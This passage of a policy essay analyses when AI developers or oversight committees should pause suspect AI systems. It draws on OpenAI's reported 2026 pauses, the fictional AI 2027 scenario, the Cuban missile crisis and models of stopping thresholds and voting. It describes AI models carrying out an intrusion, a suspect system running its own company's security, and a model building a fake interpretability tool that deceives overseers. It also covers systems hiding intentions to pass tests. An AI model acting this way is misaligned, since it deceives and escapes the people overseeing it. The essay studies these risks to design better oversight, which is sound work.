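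OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the new arrangements. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before its release.

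These measures address the faults that the incident exposed, but it is less clear which of them OpenAI had in place by 1 October. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the ban on internet access only on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

| Pause | Work OpenAI did before resuming | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
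| July: research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Checked each kind of work separately | How much work stopped, and for how long |
| Announced 18 August: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Tested its security and extended its monitoring | What evidence would allow the largest run to start |
| 20 September to 1 October: training and evaluation of the most capable models | Worked on security and containment | What test the safeguards had to pass |

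### Who decided?

OpenAI's announcement in August uses "we" throughout and doesn't identify who made the decision. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. On paper, the advisory group is in much the same position as the ExComm.

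Outsiders cannot tell whether the procedure worked like that in August or September, because there is no public account of what the advisory group recommended, whether its members disagreed or whether anyone argued for a longer pause. Altman and Pachocki explained the August pause to the public, but others may have helped decide on it. The reasons they gave may well be true, but participants' accounts can mislead, as the memoirs of the missile crisis did, and OpenAI's leaders were preparing to sell shares to the public.

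Several of the people most likely to have argued for caution had recently left OpenAI. Axios lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, who had led a team on mission alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. Andrew Freedman, the co-founder of an AI safety nonprofit, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. The threat of resignation may therefore have helped bring about the pause, but dissenters who resign can no longer raise objections in the company's meetings.

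### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, between the intrusion and the August pause, staff of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 employees signed it, including Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the American government to support an international effort to create the technical and political means of slowing AI development. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

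The statement does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories thought no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The headline calls this a prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but each fears losing if it does so alone.

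Three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had slowed down alone. The signatories' claim is therefore too strong if it covers pauses of a week or two, though it may still hold for longer ones. At the end of November OpenAI said that its pause in training and evaluation had hurt it competitively, and proposed common rules requiring every developer to show that its safeguards worked before going past agreed limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify the first limit or the evidence a company would need to go past it.

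A signatory gives up very little by supporting a future slowdown, especially one that somebody else is asked to organise. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, complained that technology companies often say one thing in public while their lobbyists do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. But OpenAI gave something up in the August pause, so its leaders did more than voice concern.

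### When the rival is China

Government officials, who might sit on a committee like the one in AI 2027, have been less willing than the companies to consider stopping. In a 2025 podcast interview, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on regardless and that Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

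Vance's answer is closer to the truth about most such decisions. A politician can't know how he would vote until he knows how strong the evidence is, how far behind the rival is and whether the rival might agree to stop too. If a member of a crisis committee held Bessent's view, no warning sign from the AI system itself, however clear, could change his vote.

OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against Bessent's view, since the company stopped work while a close competitor publicly declined to. But that competitor was also American. OpenAI risked losing customers and investors, whereas officials who fear China think a pause would risk the country's security.

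The pauses were also short. Two weeks in August and 11 days in September make 25 days. OpenBrain, the company in AI 2027, was two months ahead of its Chinese rival. If it had stopped all work for 25 days while the rival continued at the same speed, it would have lost

25 / 61 ≈ 41 percent

of its lead. OpenAI stopped only some of its work, so it probably lost less than 25 days of progress. The fictional committee had to consider a slowdown that would use up the entire lead, with no promise that the problem would be solved by then.

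The evidence also differed. OpenAI was reacting to things its models had already done, including an intrusion that the victim had reported to the police. Nobody could dismiss this as a false alarm, and the company could start by fixing the security weaknesses. The evidence against Agent-4 was circumstantial, and the researchers had no proven remedy. A committee that readily pauses for two weeks to close a security gap may still refuse to pause indefinitely over a suspicion about a system's goals. Pachocki wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", which is a weaker claim than saying that companies should stop.

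Finally, the public hears mainly about the times a company pauses. If its leaders see a warning sign, discuss it and carry on, they have no reason to announce it. Three pauses would suggest much more caution if OpenAI had received three serious warnings in those months than if it had received thirty. In August, OpenAI held back its largest training run without setting a start date. A tougher test would be whether a company keeps holding back such a run while a competitor overtakes it.

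## The vote on a suspect AI compared with the choices of 1962

The longer a company pauses its use of a suspect AI system, the more the pause costs, so a committee has to decide how much danger would justify the cost. It doesn't need to be sure that the system is dangerous.

### The stopping threshold

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for choices like this. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, apply it to a governor who must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. Suppose that stopping costs C and a catastrophe costs L, in the same units, and that p is the probability of a catastrophe if the system stays in use. Going on then costs pL on average, while stopping costs C whether or not the danger was real. Stopping is cheaper when

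pL > C, or p > C/L

A committee should stop the AI once the probability of catastrophe exceeds C/L, where C is the total loss from stopping it and L is the loss from a catastrophe. If C is 5 and L is 100, the threshold is 5 percent.

This is the probability of a catastrophe, which may be much lower than the probability that the system is misaligned. If a misaligned system would cause a catastrophe one time in five, a 25 percent chance of misalignment means a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. In that case, a leader who waits until misalignment is more likely than not has waited too long.

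People will disagree about C and L. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares the growth AI might bring with the risk of extinction. How much risk is acceptable depends largely on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, someone choosing on behalf of society should accept very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth. If it does so slowly, the acceptable risk is much larger and rises with the expected growth.

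A company may also count only part of the loss. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a catastrophe ruins every AI company, but each company considers only the damage to itself. A company that counts a third of L has a threshold three times as high, or 15 percent in the example. Its leaders and a government official could agree exactly on the danger and still vote differently.

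### Pausing to test

Doctors often have a third choice besides treating a patient or doing nothing, because they can order a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) therefore uses two thresholds, with testing the best choice between them.

Suppose a short pause causes a loss of 1 and allows a test that always reveals whether the system would cause a catastrophe. The committee then stops the system, for a further loss of 5, only if the danger is real, so the expected loss from testing is 1 + 5p, where p is the probability of catastrophe. The expected loss is 100p from going on and 5 from stopping outright, so testing is the best choice when p is between about 1 and 80 percent.

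The result depends heavily on the quality of the test. If the system can hide its intentions well enough to pass nine times in ten, testing costs

1 + p(0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 100) = 1 + 90.5p

Pausing to test now beats going on only if p is above 10.5 percent, and beats stopping only if p is below 4.4 percent. Since p cannot be both, the test is never worth the pause. The chief executive's plan in AI 2027 relied on roughly this kind of test while keeping the system running.

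### When a rival may cause the same catastrophe

So far the calculation has assumed that stopping removes the danger. Suppose instead that if the committee stops a dangerous system, a rival will cause the same catastrophe anyway with probability r. Stopping now costs C + rpL, and the threshold becomes

p > C / ((1 − r)L)

| Chance that a rival causes the same catastrophe | Stopping threshold when C/L is 5% |
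|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% or more | Stopping is never cheaper |

If the rival might cause a catastrophe even when the committee's own system is safe, and continuing would prevent it, the threshold is even higher.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines the extreme case in which each side expects the other to keep accelerating and whoever comes second gets almost nothing. The loss from a shared catastrophe then appears on both sides of each player's comparison and cancels out, so even an enormous loss deters neither player. Tan concludes that smaller disasters will not slow the race either.

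That conclusion depends on assuming that the rival will carry on regardless. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models two countries that each choose whether to race or pause, and calculates how severe a catastrophe must be before pausing serves a country's own interest. The threshold depends on whether the rival pauses or races on. If the catastrophe would be severe enough, both countries pause out of self-interest. In some other cases, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, so diplomacy could decide the outcome.

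Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* for two companies that can see each other's progress. The companies race when the risk is low, but unrestrained racing is no longer stable when the risk is high enough. The leader can then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their latest systems, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

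Stopping alone still achieves much less than stopping together. In one model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader starts six months ahead and can pause for about 12 months before its rival overtakes it. The chance of a global catastrophe is 29 percent if the leader pauses alone at the best moment, and 6.7 percent if both sides pause for 24 months. Gan assumes that three racing companies would take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms every human expert, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, using figures from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan estimates that a shared limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 percent. Because these estimates rest on assumed figures, they illustrate how much coordination could matter but do not forecast the risk.

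A committee should therefore not treat r as fixed. Before voting, the committee in AI 2027 could have asked what China would do if OpenBrain stopped, and what China would accept in return for stopping too.

### Ten votes

A vote adds another difficulty, because the committee may misjudge the system even if its members agree on the threshold. Suppose that each of ten members judges rightly with probability 0.6, independently of the others. If the system is dangerous, the chance that at least k of them vote to stop it is

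the sum, for j from k to 10, of (10 choose j) × 0.6ʲ × 0.4¹⁰⁻ʲ

If the system is safe, each member wrongly votes to stop it with probability 0.4, so 0.4 and 0.6 change places.

| Votes needed to stop | Chance of stopping a dangerous system | Chance of needlessly stopping a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 63% | 17% |
| Four | 95% | 62% |

Neither rule is best in every case. Suppose, leaving the rival aside for now, that the loss is still 5 for stopping the system and 100 for a catastrophe, and that the chance of a catastrophe, as estimated before the vote, is 20 percent. The average loss is then 8.6 if stopping takes six votes, 4.5 if it takes four, and 5 if the committee stops the system without voting. Under these assumptions, stopping without a vote is better than requiring a majority.

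This happens because each vote is weak evidence. A vote to stop multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a vote to continue divides them by the same number. If the committee splits five to five, the votes cancel out and the probability of danger is still 20 percent, four times the threshold. After a vote of six to four to continue, as in AI 2027, the probability is 10 percent. It falls just below 5 percent only when seven members favour continuing.

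The general principle is to require more votes for whichever decision would do more harm if it were wrong. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this on 174,384 votes that 28 language models cast in tasks such as checking facts and reviewing computer code. They chose voting rules using half of the items and tried them on the other half. Setting the rule according to the severity of each kind of error reduced the average loss from 60.25 under majority voting to 52.50. Allowing for the models' tendency to make the same errors reduced it further, to 50.77.

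### Why more members may not help

The best-known argument for large committees is the 1785 jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. It concerns a majority vote on a question with two possible answers. If all members are equally reliable, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

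The weak point is that members' votes may not be independent. A secret ballot prevents members from copying one another, but they may all have read the same misleading report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls such influences common causes, and includes shared evidence, concepts and methods among them. Even a very large group cannot do better than the facts available to it allow.

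To see how much this matters, suppose that one briefing goes to everybody. It is sound 70 percent of the time, and each member who reads a sound briefing has a 75 percent chance of judging rightly. When it is misleading, each member has only a 25 percent chance. Each member is still right 60 percent of the time overall:

0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6

| Members | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one shared briefing |
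|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% |

With a shared briefing, expanding the committee from 11 members to 101 gains one percentage point. Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem either, because the four-vote rule on a ten-member committee now stops a dangerous system 76 percent of the time instead of 95.

Consulting several AI systems may offer less protection than it seems to. Li and Hai found that taking the majority of three answers from the same model made almost no difference. Models from different developers made more varied errors, but these still overlapped a good deal. They estimated that even an unlimited number of models, each right 80 percent of the time, could make between 21 and 90 percent as many mistakes as a single model.

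A new kind of evidence can help a committee more than new members. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that an independent check multiplies the odds of being right by the ratio of its correct-pass rate to its false-pass rate. If a check passes 90 percent of safe systems and 10 percent of dangerous ones, a pass multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. In the example, that equals the effect of between five and six independent votes, provided that the suspect system cannot influence the check.

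### The two committees compared

The fictional committee of October 2027 and the ExComm differ in several ways that affect how well they could judge the danger.

| | ExComm | Oversight Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Kennedy, after hearing advice | A majority of ten members |
| What members judge | An opponent's weapons | For the company's leaders, their own product |
| Adversary | Khrushchev, in Moscow | Possibly Agent-4, which runs the company's security |
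| Main evidence | Photographs of missile sites | Odd test results and signs of deception |
| Middle course | A blockade, with a strike still possible | More training and monitoring while Agent-4 keeps working |

Kennedy could act on a minority's view, and did when he privately promised to remove the Jupiter missiles. Four worried members of the Oversight Committee cannot act on their view unless the rules let four votes stop the system. But a single decider is not safer in general, because no vote could have restrained Kennedy if he had agreed with General LeMay.

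The Bay of Pigs is a closer match for a company that judges its own product, since the CIA both planned the invasion and estimated its chances. The ExComm had a milder version of this problem. LeMay was vouching for his own service when he promised an effective air strike, but Taylor and McNamara were less confident. The Oversight Committee has government members, but they depend on OpenBrain's staff and systems for most of what they know about Agent-4.

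The most important difference is the adversary's control over the evidence. The Soviets hid a great deal in Cuba, but they could not alter the photographs that American planes took. In the ending of AI 2027 in which the company carries on, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for inspecting AI systems' inner workings, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the system's thoughts are harmless. Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that anyone who suspects a trick then sounds like a conspiracy theorist. Such a tool would mislead all ten committee members at once, so adding more members would not protect against it.

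Kennedy could also offer Khrushchev something in return for removing the missiles. The Oversight Committee could seek an agreement with China, but this would only buy time to deal with Agent-4.

The photographs proved that the missiles existed, so the ExComm argued about what to do and how Khrushchev would respond. The Oversight Committee must first decide whether there is any danger, so members who dislike stopping can reject the evidence. But the ExComm's photographs did not reveal other dangers, such as the tactical nuclear weapons.

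Both middle courses could win support from people who disagreed about what should happen next. Both also gave the adversary time, which the Soviets could use to get more missiles ready and Agent-4 could use to build a successor that would shape the evidence for the committee's next vote.

The researchers' proposal to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3 would be the nearest equivalent to the blockade. If OpenBrain kept a saved copy, it could restart Agent-4 after further tests. OpenBrain might lose its two-month lead for good, so this choice is not fully reversible either. But that would be much less harmful than an AI takeover, unless DeepCent is very likely to cause the same takeover.

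### Is 1962 a useful guide?

An AI committee may not be able to learn much from the missile crisis, which was a single case, and luck affected how it ended. Kennedy's advisers had known about nuclear weapons for 17 years and did not dispute what a warhead would do to a city, whereas forecasters' estimates of the danger from AI have differed more than a hundredfold. The ExComm also dealt with one confrontation, while an AI company has to decide repeatedly what to train and how to use it.

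Organisations that handle dangerous technology every day may be better models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on several of them to consider how the American government should run a single national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Its examples include nuclear regulators, airline crews whose junior members learn to challenge the captain, and Toyota factories where any worker can stop the production line. These organisations have learned from many small failures. An AI project might not get that chance because, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, people could not reverse a loss of control to a system more powerful than themselves.

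The main reply to these doubts is that failures of discussion do not depend on the subject. In experiments, groups choosing a pilot, a student president and a city overlooked facts that not every member knew. Directive leaders narrowed discussions about a school and a struggling business. Nobody has explained why people would share facts more fully, or give a doubter a fairer hearing, when the subject is AI.

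This reply is convincing about how a committee might go wrong, but it does not establish what the committee should choose. Kennedy's success with a blockade is no evidence for or against shutting down an AI system. The experiments also gave their groups accurate facts, so, like the 1962 crisis, they cannot show how well a committee would cope if the suspect system had tampered with the facts.

### Proposals for how a committee should decide

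Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian board of technical experts, which Congress would authorize by law to make binding decisions for the AGI project. She contrasts it with the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the President on nuclear energy and on using the atomic bomb against Japan. Four physicists advised that committee but were not full members, whereas the experts on her board would have votes. Many scientists on the bomb project disagreed with the four physicists' position.

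The project would need the board's approval before training a large model, after the first stage of training, before using the model internally and before giving it more access. At each checkpoint the technical team would have to show that continuing was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Resuming training after a pause would also require a supermajority, but a simple majority could make easily reversed decisions, such as changing the reporting rules.

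If the supermajority were seven out of ten, this would be the four-vote rule. It suits decisions where wrongly continuing is much worse than wrongly stopping, but using it at several checkpoints could make the process very strict. If each member is right 60 percent of the time and the votes at four checkpoints are independent, a safe system would pass all four only 2 percent of the time. If stopping took six votes, a safe system would pass them all 48 percent of the time and a dangerous one only 2 percent. Real members would tend to repeat their earlier judgements, which would make the effect smaller, but a board should still choose its voting rule and number of checkpoints together.

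Any member of staff could also halt a training run immediately. A designated colleague would carry out the order and have no contact with the model while on duty, so the model could not talk them out of it. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that somebody could use this power for sabotage, but thinks requiring senior approval within about an hour would limit the harm.

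A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, while the board decided how much risk was acceptable. This division fits the stopping threshold well because the probability is a question of fact, while C and L depend partly on values. When the two are kept apart, people who want to continue can less easily lower their estimate of the danger instead of admitting they would accept more risk.

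The proposal has three weaknesses:

- The board is supposed to judge technical safety and leave relations with rival countries to others. But the threshold depends on what a rival will do, so the board would need somebody else's estimate of that before it could set one. She accepts that the two subjects cannot be fully separated.
- She suggests recruiting members from a few AI safety organisations. They would know the subject, but they may have read the same research and share the same mistakes.
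- The risk team could use the project's own AI models to make forecasts if the board approved. If one of those models were misaligned, it would be advising the people who were judging it.

Other proposals have someone outside the company set the limit. Gan describes a plan by the AI Futures Project in which independent assessors estimate the risk each company is creating and the government caps it. In the project's own example, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. A government cap would address the problem of companies counting only their own share of the loss, but it would still depend on the assessors' estimates.

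The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, is much weaker. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan expects it not to slow the race, because each company would still gain as much as before by speeding up.

The American think tank IFP recommends deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too risky and at what point the government should act. Without such preparation, it warns, a frightened public and its leaders may demand a hasty and badly designed response. Once research reached that point, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power to safety work or to useful applications of existing AI. This could also reduce the cost of stopping. If a company recovered half the cost of a pause this way, C would fall from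 5 to 2.5 in the example, and the stopping threshold would fall from 5 percent to 2.5 percent.
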